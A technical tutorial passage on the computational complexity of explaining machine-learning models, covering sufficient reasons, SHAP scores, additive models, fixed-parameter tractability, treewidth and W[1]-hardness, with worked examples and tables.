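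With all three features at 1, the output is 1. A and C form a sufficient reason because A keeps the output at 1 even if B becomes 0. They also dominate the graph. B and C neither form a sufficient reason nor dominate the graph. If a set fails to dominate some vertex, we can make the output 0 by setting that vertex and every vertex that points to it to 0, and all later vertices to 1. The sufficient reasons for the all-ones input are therefore exactly the dominating sets.

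**Why they are harder still for MLPs.** Christopher Umans proved Σ₂ᵖ-completeness for a question about formulas that join terms by "or", where each term joins literals by "and". Making every literal in the last term true makes the whole formula true, and the question is whether making at most k of them true is enough to guarantee this. In the formula ¬c ∨ (a ∧ b), neither a nor b is enough alone, so the answer for k = 1 is no.

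If we build the network directly from this formula and take the input a = b = 1 and c = 0, then c alone is a sufficient reason, so the answer changes to yes and the reduction fails. Barceló and colleagues prevented this by making k + 1 copies of every variable outside the last term and requiring the formula to hold for each copy. The example becomes (¬c₁ ∨ (a ∧ b)) ∧ (¬c₂ ∨ (a ∧ b)), and fixing c₁ at 0 is no longer enough because c₂ is still free. In general, k features cannot include a variable from each of the k + 1 copies, so in at least one copy the fixed literals from the last term must guarantee on their own that the formula holds.

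**Why counting is hard for perceptrons.** We can quickly tell whether a perceptron ever outputs 1 by setting each feature to whichever value raises the total. Counting the inputs on which it outputs 1 is much harder. Suppose we have items of sizes 3, 5 and 6 and a bag that holds 8. The perceptron with total 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ − 9 outputs 1 exactly when the chosen items do not fit. This happens on three of the eight inputs, so five selections fit. Counting the selections that fit in a bag is #P-complete, and the same construction turns every instance of that problem into a perceptron.

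This hardness depends on large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the features one by one and record how many selections reach each possible total. This takes pseudo-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the values of the numbers rather than their number of digits. Barceló and colleagues also note that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a perceptron to any desired relative accuracy. For MLPs, neither small weights nor approximation helps in general. Even a rough estimate would have to distinguish zero from any other count, which would reveal whether the network ever outputs 1.

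### Local and global explanations

A sufficient reason explains a model's output on one input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares these local explanations with global ones, which must hold for every input. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output on every input.

The global question is simpler in one respect, because there is exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, whereas a single output can have exponentially many minimal local ones. To see why there is only one, suppose changing several features together flips the output. If we change them one at a time, the output must flip at some step, so one of them can flip the output by itself on some input. Every global sufficient reason must contain each feature that can do this, and together these features are enough.

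| Smallest sufficient reason | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| MLPs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

We can disprove the claim that k features are enough to determine an MLP's output by listing k + 1 features that matter and, for each one, giving two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. This places the question in coNP. In a decision tree, a feature matters if the paths to two leaves with different outputs conflict only on that feature, so a program can find the features that matter by checking every pair of leaves.

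Perceptrons show the opposite pattern. In the total 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 6x₃ + x₄ − 6, the feature x₄ could change the output only if the other three contributed exactly 5, which is impossible because they contribute even numbers. If the constant is −5 instead, x₄ matters, because the others can contribute exactly 4. Deciding whether one small weight matters can therefore require deciding whether some of the other weights add up to an exact target, which is NP-complete. The local question avoids this because the input already gives each feature a value, and only the worst case counts.

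### Why exact SHAP scores involve counting

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, gives each feature a score instead of selecting a set. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when we know only the values of the features in S. If we learn the features one at a time, each changes this average by some amount. A feature's score is its average change over all orders of learning them:

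score of i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

A small network outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0, and its input here is (1, 1, 0). If all eight inputs are equally likely, the network's average output is 1/2 before we know any of the feature values.

| Order of learning | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ | Change from x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
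| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| **SHAP score** | **1/4** | **3/8** | **−1/8** |

The changes in each row add up to 1/2, because the average moves from 1/2 to the actual output of 1. The scores therefore always add up to the actual output minus the average output. Subtracting their sum from the actual output gives the average, and an average of 1/2 over eight inputs means the network outputs 1 on four of them. Exact SHAP scores for an MLP therefore give a count that is #P-hard to compute.

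Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that the connection also runs the other way when the features are independent. If a program can compute a model's average output for any choice of probabilities, it can compute the SHAP scores in polynomial time. To score a feature, it needs the sum of v(S) over all sets S of k other features, for each k, once with the feature set to its actual value and once with the alternative. There are exponentially many such sets, but the program can get the sums indirectly:

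1. It picks a number z. For each of the n other features, it uses the actual value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise draws the feature at random as usual.
2. The features are still independent, so the program can compute the average output. Multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, this average equals V₀ + zV₁ + z²V₂ + … + zⁿVₙ, where Vₖ is the sum for sets of size k.
3. Repeating this with n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, and their solution is the n + 1 sums.

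With independent features, exact SHAP is therefore easy whenever the average output is easy to compute. This covers linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of several trees. For linear regression, the average output is the output on the average input. Logistic regression lacks this property because it passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact SHAP is #P-hard for logistic regression, and so also for neural networks with sigmoid units, which apply the same curve.

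Real features are rarely independent. A common alternative to assuming independence is to treat the rows of a dataset as the only possible inputs. The average output can then be computed in one pass over the rows, but Van den Broeck and colleagues found that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its features. For each set S of features, the scores depend on the average output over the rows that match the explained input on S.

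TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for trees, is fast despite this because it typically computes interventional SHAP rather than the conditional SHAP described above. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares these two definitions and a third, baseline SHAP. Conditional SHAP averages over the data that match the known features. Interventional SHAP inserts the known values into data drawn without regard to them, and baseline SHAP inserts them into one fixed reference input.

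| Model | Independent features | Dataset, interventional | Dataset, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, additive tree ensembles | P | P | #P-hard |
| Tree ensembles that take a majority vote | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Networks with sigmoid units | #P-hard | not in P unless P = NP | #P-hard |

Even baseline SHAP is hard to compute for trees combined by majority vote. For a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, Marzouk and colleagues build one tree per clause. Each tree votes 1 if its clause is true and an extra feature is 1. They add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause tree does. The explained input is all ones and the reference input is all zeros, so each set of known features corresponds to an assignment. The extra feature has a positive score exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

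Exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently for some networks. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarized networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all −1 or +1. They showed that computing exact SHAP is hard even with a single hidden layer if the width is unbounded, but takes polynomial time for any fixed width, however many layers there are. These theorems cover only exact scores, so they do not rule out estimating SHAP scores by sampling, as practical tools often do.

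### Models that add up separate contributions

For perceptrons, small sufficient reasons are easy to find because each feature contributes separately to the total. Generalized additive models keep this structure but let each contribution be any function of its feature, so the total is β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ). The functions can be splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), boosted trees, or small neural networks. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how hard these models are to explain.

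| Question | Few values per feature, any functions | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-hard |
| Smallest change that flips the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is a feature redundant on all inputs? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Exact SHAP, regression | P | P | #P-complete |
| Exact SHAP, classification | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

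To find a smallest sufficient reason, an algorithm again works out how far freeing each feature could move the model's score against the prediction, and frees the features with the smallest effect first. It only needs the highest and lowest values of each feature's function. If a feature has a few possible values, the algorithm can try them all, and for splines it can use calculus. For a neural network, even one with a single input, finding the highest and lowest values can be hard.

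Redundancy is the only question that continuous inputs can make easier. When each feature takes only a few values, a feature's contribution can vary without ever changing the output, as with the even weights above. With continuous inputs, the total can generally get arbitrarily close to the threshold, so any variation in a contribution changes the output for some input.

The last two rows differ because the SHAP scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. A regression model outputs the total, so each function can be scored separately. A classifier applies a step function to the total, and computing its average output again requires counting. For features with few values, the count takes pseudo-polynomial time, so Bassan and colleagues suggest rounding a model's coefficients to make its explanations practical to compute.

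The additive structure helps even when the functions are networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies sufficient reasons that must hold when each free feature can move by a small amount ε. Refaeli and colleagues report that the number of verifier calls needed to find a smallest sufficient reason grows only linearly for these models, unlike for general networks.

Refaeli and colleagues then proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if functions can depend on several features together, even if no function depends on more than some constant number of features. The perceptron method fails because the effects of individual features can no longer be added. A function of three features can represent a clause of 3-SAT, so a sum of such functions can encode a whole formula.

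They found two ways around this. The first is to limit how much the groups of interacting features overlap, which makes the problem tractable again. The second is to require more of an explanation. In one example, two functions share the free feature x₂. They contribute −2 and 3 if x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so x₂ doesn't affect the output. A "strongly sufficient" explanation must also hold if each function can choose its own value of x₂. Here that allows a total of −4, so the explanation fails. The stricter condition lets an algorithm analyse each function separately. Every explanation that meets it is still a sufficient reason, though a smaller ordinary one may exist. In tests on nine benchmarks, these methods gave much smaller explanations than dropping features one at a time, and often ran faster.

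### Explanations that hold with high probability

A strict sufficient reason can be too large to be useful, because a single unusual input with a different output rules out a smaller one. Many researchers therefore require only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ, say 95%. This weaker requirement can make explanations harder to find.

In the small network, the output on (1, 1, 0) is 1. With no features fixed, a random input gives the same output with probability 1/2. If we fix x₃ at 0, the probability drops to 1/4. Fixing more features can thus make a local explanation worse. This undermines the method of dropping one feature at a time, which stops when no single feature can be dropped, even though dropping two together might work. For local explanations with a probability threshold, finding a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard even for decision trees,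 whereas the strict version takes polynomial time.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) showed that global explanations do not have this problem. It treats all these tasks as the single task of finding a small set S whose value is at least δ. For a global sufficient reason, the value is the chance that two random inputs agreeing on S get the same output. In the small network, this chance is 1/2 for the empty set and rises to 5/8 for {x₃}.

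A model with two outputs is enough to see why adding a feature to S never lowers the average chance that two inputs with the same values on S get the same output. If the output is 1 with probability p once we know those values, two such inputs drawn independently get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Learning another feature replaces p with values that average to p, and because p² + (1 − p)² is convex, the average chance of agreement cannot go down.

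A value is monotone if it never falls as the set of features grows. For monotone values, dropping features one at a time does end with a set from which nothing can be removed. Bassan and colleagues concluded that one can find such global explanations in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the rows of a dataset are the only possible inputs, the same holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. This is consistent with the coNP-completeness of the strict global question, which covers all 2ⁿ inputs. A guarantee that covers only the rows of a dataset may fail on new data.

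Finding the smallest set is still hard, but two further properties make approximation possible. The value is submodular if the gain from adding a feature never increases as the set grows, and supermodular if the gain never decreases. Bassan and colleagues proved that, when features are independent, the value is supermodular for global sufficient reasons and submodular for global contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that tend to flip the output when changed.

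For submodular values, an algorithm can start with an empty set and repeatedly add the feature with the largest gain. A 1982 theorem by Laurence Wolsey bounds the size of the result. On a dataset with |D| rows, the contrastive reason it finds is at most O(ln |D|) times the size of the smallest one. The bound for sufficient reasons is weaker, and both bounds assume independent features, which few real datasets have. For local explanations of neural networks and tree ensembles, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even on a dataset with one row.

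## Fixed-parameter tractability, or when one small quantity makes a hard problem solvable

The classes P, NP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P measure running time only against the size of the input, which is a coarse measure of difficulty. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, but it is feasible when the network has only a few ReLU units, even if it has many input features. A hardness proof can use networks in which every relevant quantity is large, but in a network that somebody wants to explain, one of those quantities may be small.

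Parameterized complexity theory takes such quantities into account. In their textbook *Parameterized Algorithms*, Cygan, Fomin and colleagues (2016) credit Rod Downey and Michael Fellows with proposing the theory's systematic study in the late 1980s, though a few parameterized algorithms already existed.

### Parameters, FPT and XP

A parameter is a number attached to an instance, such as explanation size or network depth, that we measure separately from the input size. An instance of a parameterized problem is therefore a pair consisting of the input and its parameter k. If several quantities matter, we can use their sum as k.

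A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the input size, c is a constant that does not depend on k, and f is a computable function that may grow very fast.

XP is the class of parameterized problems solvable in time n to the power f(k). For each fixed k this is also polynomial time, but the exponent grows with k. When k = 10, doubling the input size doubles the running time of an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ·n steps, but multiplies it by 1,024 for an algorithm that takes nᵏ steps.

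### Vertex Cover, one edge at a time

Vertex Cover asks whether at most k vertices can touch every edge of a graph. Trying every set of k vertices takes roughly nᵏ steps, so the problem is in XP. It is also FPT, because every cover must contain at least one endpoint of every edge. An algorithm can use this fact as follows, starting with no vertices chosen:

1. If the chosen vertices touch every edge, answer yes.
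2. If some edge is still uncovered but k vertices are already in use, abandon this branch.
3. Otherwise, pick an uncovered edge and repeat the procedure twice, adding one endpoint the first time and the other endpoint the second time.

If every branch fails, the answer is no.

On the graph with edges AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, with k = 2, the algorithm picks AB first. If it adds A, the next uncovered edge is BC, and if it adds B, the next is AC. In either case it can then add either endpoint of that edge, which gives four branches.

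| First edge | Vertex added | Second edge | Vertex added | Edges still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A | BC | B | CD, DE |
| AB | A | BC | C | DE |
| AB | B | AC | A | CD, DE |
| AB | B | AC | C | DE |

Every branch has used two vertices and left an edge uncovered, so the answer is no. With k = 3, the second branch can continue. The algorithm picks DE, adds D, and finds the cover A, C and D.

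If a cover with at most k vertices exists, it contains an endpoint of each edge the algorithm picks, so some branch adds only vertices from that cover and succeeds within k steps. Each step doubles the number of branches, and no branch is longer than k steps, so there are at most 2ᵏ branches. Each step takes one pass through the graph, so the total running time is 2ᵏ times a polynomial. Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, in a book chapter also titled *Parameterized Algorithms*, give the bound 2ᵏ·k·n for a close variant and note that this is still polynomial in n when k grows in proportion to log n.

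Now let n = 1,000 and k = 10. The search has at most 1,024 branches and 2,047 steps. Ten vertices can touch at most 9,945 edges in such a graph, so if the graph has more edges than that, the answer is no and no search is needed. Otherwise the search checks about 20 million edges, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Clique also asks about k vertices, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, contrasts it with Vertex Cover. The obvious algorithm for Clique tries every set of k vertices. For n = 1,000 and k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about eight million years. Branching works for Vertex Cover because an uncovered edge leaves only two options, and both use up one of the k vertices. It doesn't help Clique in the same way, because the natural choice there is whether to include some vertex,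 and leaving it out brings us no closer to the limit k.

Translating the instance into Vertex Cover and using the fast algorithm for that problem doesn't help either. A clique of 10 vertices among 1,000 corresponds to a cover of 990 vertices in the complement graph, so the algorithm would explore up to 2⁹⁹⁰ branches.

Whether a problem is fixed-parameter tractable depends on the parameter as well as the problem. Clique becomes FPT with a different parameter, the maximum number of neighbours Δ that any vertex has. Fomin and colleagues describe an algorithm that tries each vertex in turn as a member of the clique. The other members must be among its neighbours, so there are at most 2^Δ sets to check per vertex. With 1,000 vertices and Δ = 20, this means about a billion sets.

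Some parameters do not even give an XP algorithm. Deciding whether a graph can be coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour is NP-complete for k = 3. An XP algorithm with parameter k would solve that case in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

### How large f(k) can be

Much of the research on FPT algorithms is about making f(k) smaller. One improvement for Vertex Cover is to pick a vertex with at least three neighbours and branch on whether it is in the cover. If it isn't, all its neighbours must be, so this branch adds at least three vertices to the cover. When no vertex has more than two neighbours, the graph consists of paths and cycles, and the problem is easy to solve. Branching this way reduces the number of branches to about 1.4656ᵏ.

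Random choices can help too. If four vertices are all joined to each other, a cover must contain at least three of them, so one picked at random from the four is in the cover with probability at least 3/4. *A Faster Randomized Algorithm for Vertex Cover* (Clinch, Gaspers and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates such branching rules automatically. The resulting algorithm runs in time 1.25281ᵏ times a polynomial, compared with 1.25284ᵏ for the previous best. For k = 100, 2ᵏ is about 10³⁰, 1.4656ᵏ is about 4 × 10¹⁶, and 1.25281ᵏ is about six billion.

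On large enough inputs, an algorithm based on the 3-SAT breakthroughs of October 2026 will be faster than all of these. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that those results imply a subexponential algorithm for Vertex Cover. But an algorithm with a better growth rate may be useless on any input that fits in a computer.

*Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) gives an extreme example of an algorithm that is fast in theory but impractical. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or deleting at most k edges in total can turn a graph into groups in which every pair of vertices is joined, with no edges between groups. Firbas and Sorge proved that it has an algorithm whose running time grows subexponentially in k, meaning more slowly than cᵏ for every constant c above 1. The method translates the problem into 3-SAT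 formulas, and the bound on the number of clauses is k times a constant that exceeds 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ even for the smallest useful setting. They acknowledge that their algorithm does not compete with ordinary branching on instances of practical size.

The definition of FPT sets no limit on f. If f(k) is 2 to the power 2ᵏ, it exceeds 10³⁰⁸ at k = 10, and an XP algorithm that takes n³ steps at k = 3 may be much more useful. An FPT result shows that k can be kept out of the exponent of n, but whether anyone can run the algorithm depends on f.

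### Parameters for models and explanations

Explanation size is a natural parameter because a person who asks why a bank refused a loan can use two or three features but not two hundred. One such problem is to find the smallest set of features whose change flips a model's output. For any model that runs in polynomial time, we can try flipping every set of at most k features, so this problem is in XP. For an MLP with 1,000 binary features, testing all single features and pairs takes about 500,000 runs, but there are about 10²³ sets of ten.

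Almost every explanation question is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of features, but this is seldom useful. To find a smallest sufficient reason by brute force, we treat each feature as fixed, free with value 0, or free with value 1, and run the model on all 3ⁿ combinations for n features. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for MLPs, but with 20 features the search takes only about 3.5 billion runs. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, which makes the method infeasible.

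A decision tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so limiting the depth limits the size of the tree. Limiting the depth of an MLP does not make verification tractable, because the hardness proofs need only one hidden layer. The number of ReLU units is a better parameter, because an FPT algorithm can verify a network with r of them by solving at most 2ʳ linear programs. Limiting width can also help. Marzouk and colleagues showed that exact SHAP scores for binarized networks can be computed in polynomial time for every fixed width. For ensembles such as random forests, the number of trees can also serve as the parameter.

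### What "tree-like" means

Another group of parameters measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?*, a forum post by Dalcy, explains the idea with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of random variables in which each variable depends directly on its neighbours. Calculating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general. Suppose 100 variables, each with two possible values, form a chain. We could find the probabilities for the last variable by adding up all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, but it is much faster to work along the chain, because the probabilities for each variable depend only on those for the one before it. Each step takes four multiplications, so the whole calculation takes about 400.

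Treewidth extends this idea to other graphs. We place the vertices in overlapping groups, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree. The two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any such arrangement. For the graph with edges AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, the bags {A, B, C}, {C, D} and {D, E} in a row give width 2, and no arrangement does better because triangle ABC must fit in one bag. Trees have treewidth 1, and a graph whose n vertices are all joined to each other has treewidth n − 1.

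Small bags help because they separate the graph. In the example, once we decide whether C is in a vertex cover, the choices for A and B no longer affect the choices for D and E. A program can therefore go through the bags in order. For each way of choosing vertices from the current bag, it records the smallest cover of everything processed so far. A bag with t + 1 vertices has at most 2ᵗ⁺¹ such choices, so Vertex Cover is FPT with treewidth as the parameter, even if the cover contains thousands of vertices.

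Dalcy conjectures that many NP-hardness results matter little in practice because natural instances are low in treewidth or some similar quantity. One reader replied that Clique and many other problems do not become easy in this way. Another supported the conjecture with a 1998 proof by Mikkel Thorup about control-flow graphs, which record the order in which a program's instructions can run. Thorup proved that these graphs have treewidth below 7 for C programs without "goto" statements. Ordinary neural networks are less promising because two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each already form a graph of treewidth 1,000. A dense network therefore has low treewidth only if it is narrow.

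Rank-width is a related measure that can be small even for some dense graphs. We can split a graph's vertices into two sides and use a table of 0s and 1s to record which vertices on one side are joined to which on the other. Rank-width is small if every table in some tree of successive splits has low rank, computed with arithmetic modulo 2. In a graph with all possible edges, every table contains only 1s, so its rows are identical and its rank is 1. Such a graph therefore has rank-width 1, although its treewidth is as large as possible. Small treewidth always implies small rank-width, since a graph of treewidth t has rank-width at most 3·2ᵗ⁻¹.

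### Which explanations are tractable

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, applied these ideas to models that people often regard as transparent. They studied the following types, all with binary features:

- decision trees;
- decision lists, which try "if … then" rules in order and use the first that applies;
- decision sets, which give one output if any of their rules applies and the other output if none does;
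- ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test features in the same order on every path;
- ensembles of each type, which take a majority vote. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) covered trees, lists and sets again in Part I of an extended version, with some stronger results, and left decision diagrams for a second part.

They distinguish four kinds of explanation, which we can illustrate with a decision list from the paper:

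1. If x = 1 and y = 1, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if x = 0 and z = 0, output 1.
3. Otherwise, if y = 0 and z = 1, output 0.
4. Otherwise, output 1.

On the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, the third rule applies and the output is 0.

| Kind of explanation | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local abductive | a sufficient reason for one output | y and z |
| Local contrastive | features whose change can flip one output | y alone, or z alone |
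| Global abductive | values that guarantee a given output on every input | x = 1 and y = 1 guarantee 0 |
| Global contrastive | values that rule out a given output on every input | x = 0 and z = 0 rule out 0 |

Unlike the global sufficient reasons of Bassan and colleagues, a global abductive explanation fixes particular values that lead to one particular output.

For each kind of explanation, the problem is to find either the smallest one or just one from which nothing can be dropped. Across all model types and parameter choices, Part I alone has 2,304 combinations to classify.

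The algorithm for finding small contrastive explanations of decision lists branches much like the one for Vertex Cover. It chooses a rule with the opposite output and flips whatever features must change for that rule to apply. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm tries to stop it from applying by flipping each of its features in turn, except those already flipped or needed by the chosen rule.

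Suppose the algorithm chooses rule 4 in the example. Rule 4 has no conditions, but rule 3 applies first. Flipping y stops rule 3 from applying and makes the output 1, so y alone is an explanation. Flipping z also stops rule 3 from applying, but then rule 2 applies, and the algorithm has to flip x as well to reach rule 4. If the algorithm chooses rule 2 instead, it flips only z and finds the other one-feature explanation.

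If no rule has more than *a* conditions, each step has at most *a* options, and the search stops after *k* flips. Ordyniak and colleagues prove a running time of about *a*ᵏ times the square of the list's size. With five conditions per rule and explanations of at most four features, the search has at most 625 branches for each rule the algorithm chooses, which is practical.

**Models as circuits.** Most of their other FPT results come from translating a model into a Boolean circuit. This is a network of gates that compute "and", "or" and "not", and has nothing to do with the circuits that interpretability researchers look for in neural networks. The translation of a decision tree uses one "and" gate for each leaf with output 0, which checks the tests on the path to that leaf. An "or" gate combines them. For a tree that outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0, this gives

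(x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₃),

which is true exactly when the tree outputs 0. If the tree has fewer leaves with output 1, the translation can use those instead.

Removing the "and" gates leaves a circuit with no cycles, so its treewidth is at most 1. Putting back each gate raises the treewidth by at most 1. A tree with L leaves of the rarer kind therefore becomes a circuit of treewidth at most L + 1 and rank-width at most 3·2ᴸ. For an ensemble, the translation joins the trees' circuits with one majority gate, and L becomes the total number of such leaves across all the trees. Decision lists are similar, with the number of rules replacing the number of leaves.

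For decision diagrams, the relevant quantity is width, roughly the number of boxes in the flowchart that test the same feature. If all the diagrams in an ensemble test features in the same order, their circuits can be lined up layer by layer, and the combined circuit stays narrow however long the diagrams are. But if the orders differ, the layers don't match, so the proof has to limit the total size of each diagram instead.

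**Why low rank-width is enough.** We next write "S is a sufficient reason" as a statement about sets of gates. Let A be a set of gates that could be exactly the gates with value 1, so an "and" gate is in A exactly when all its inputs are, an "or" gate when at least one is, and a "not" gate when its input is not. S is a sufficient reason if every such A that agrees with the explained input on S gives the final gate the same value as the explained input does. This statement has the same length for every circuit and can be written in monadic second-order logic, which allows the phrases "for every vertex" and "for every set of vertices".

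Bergougnoux and colleagues proved that, for a fixed statement of this kind, finding the smallest set that makes it true is FPT with rank-width as the parameter. The general idea behind such theorems is to process the graph piece by piece. Two partial solutions on one side of a split are interchangeable, or of the same type, if every way of completing them on the other side gives the same result for both. The number of types depends on the rank-width and the statement but not on the size of the graph, so the algorithm only needs to keep the smallest partial solution of each type.

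Majority gates need an extended logic that can also express "at least m members". The theorem allows only a constant number of these gates. An ensemble needs one, but a neural network of step units needs about one per unit, so the theorem does not cover networks of realistic size.

The table lists the main tractable cases. "Irreducible" means that nothing can be dropped from the explanation, and "diagram" means an ordered binary decision diagram.

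| Model | Explanation | Parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree or diagram | irreducible, all four kinds | none needed | P |
| One decision tree or diagram | smallest local contrastive | none needed | P |
| One decision tree | smallest of the other three kinds | explanation size | XP |
| Ensemble of trees, or of diagrams with the same feature order | irreducible of all four kinds, or smallest local contrastive | number of models | XP |
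| Ensemble of trees | smallest, all four kinds | number of trees + leaves of the rarer kind per tree | FPT |
| Ensemble of decision lists or sets | smallest, all four kinds | number of models + rules per model | FPT |
| Fixed number of decision lists or sets | smallest local contrastive | conditions per rule + explanation size | FPT |
| Ensemble of diagrams, same feature order | smallest, all four kinds | number of diagrams + width | FPT |
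| Ensemble of diagrams, different feature orders | smallest, all four kinds | number of diagrams + size of the largest | FPT |
| Any model that runs in polynomial time | smallest local contrastive | explanation size | XP |

The XP result for tree ensembles comes from merging the trees into one large decision tree. The algorithm attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, and labels each final leaf by majority vote. Two trees with 100 leaves each become one tree with up to 10,000 leaves, which is manageable. Ten such trees would need up to 10²⁰ leaves, and random forests often contain a hundred trees or more.

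The FPT result for the same ensembles keeps the number of trees out of the exponent of n, but it requires both few trees and few leaves of one kind in each tree. The function f is also likely to be enormous, since it is typically a tower of exponentials in theorems based on monadic second-order logic. These results are more useful for identifying which quantities make the problem hard than as algorithms for real forests.

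In most rows of the table, using explanation size alone as the parameter gives at best an XP algorithm. Ordyniak and colleagues found that computing the smallest sufficient reason is W[1]-hard in this parameter even for a single decision tree, so the problem is probably not FPT.

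## The W hierarchy and proofs that a small parameter does not help

Suppose a decision tree has 1,000 features and we want to know whether five of them are enough to explain an output. Trying every set of five takes about eight trillion checks. An algorithm that takes f(k)·nᶜ steps could be far faster. To argue that no such algorithm exists, theorists again translate a problem they believe is hard into the new one. Ordinary reductions do not work here because they can turn a small parameter into a large one.

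### Reductions that keep the parameter small

The polynomial-time reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover replaces the parameter k with n − k, so it does not turn the FPT algorithm for Vertex Cover into one for Clique.

Marx (2014), in *W[1]-hardness*, uses nearly the same example to motivate a stricter definition. A parameterized reduction from problem A to problem B turns each instance x with parameter k into an instance x′ with parameter k′, under three conditions:

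- The answer to the new instance is yes exactly when the answer to the old one is yes.
- The translation takes at most f(k)·nᶜ steps.
- The new parameter k′ is at most g(k), for some function g that does not depend on n.

Suppose B has an algorithm that takes h(k′)·|x′|ᵈ steps. The translated instance has length at most f(k)·nᶜ, so translating and then solving takes about h(g(k))·f(k)ᵈ·nᶜᵈ steps. The exponent of n is still a constant, so an FPT algorithm for B gives one for A.

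The translation from Clique to Vertex Cover breaks the third condition. Bläsius, in *Lower Bounds*, gives a similar translation that meets it. Independent Set asks whether a graph has k vertices with no two joined by an edge. These vertices form a clique in the complement graph, so taking the complement translates either problem into the other without changing k, and therefore either both problems are FPT or neither is.

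Many classic NP-hardness proofs fail the third condition too. A typical proof from 3-SAT builds one small piece of the new instance for every variable and every clause, so the size of the required solution grows with the formula.

### W[1] and W[2]

W[1] is the class of problems that have a parameterized reduction to Clique, with the clique size k as the parameter. A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique has a parameterized reduction to it, so an FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for Clique. After decades of failed attempts to find such an algorithm, most theorists believe that none exists, and they usually state this as the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1].

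Many proofs start from a variant of Clique called Multicoloured Clique. Every vertex has one of k colours, and the question is whether the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour. We can translate Clique into this problem without changing the parameter k by replacing each vertex with k copies, one per colour, and joining two copies of different colours whenever the original vertices are joined.

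Dominating Set seems to be harder than Clique. It asks whether a graph has k vertices such that every other vertex is joined to at least one of them. We can check a proposed clique of k vertices with about k²/2 look-ups, however large the graph is, but to check a dominating set we have to go through all the other vertices.

Marx and Bläsius both prove that Dominating Set is at least as hard as Clique. They start from the multicoloured version of Independent Set and change the graph as follows:

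1. Join all vertices of the same colour to each other.
2. For each colour, add two new vertices and join both to every vertex of that colour.
3. For each original edge uv between two colours, add a new vertex and join it to every vertex of those colours except u and v.

A set of k vertices can dominate both extra vertices for every colour only if it contains one original vertex of each colour. The vertex added for the edge uv then has a neighbour in the set, unless the set contains both u and v. So k vertices can dominate the new graph exactly when the original graph has k vertices, one of each colour, with no edges between them.

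Nobody has found a parameterized reduction in the other direction, and most theorists think none exists. NP-complete problems, by contrast, all reduce to each other.

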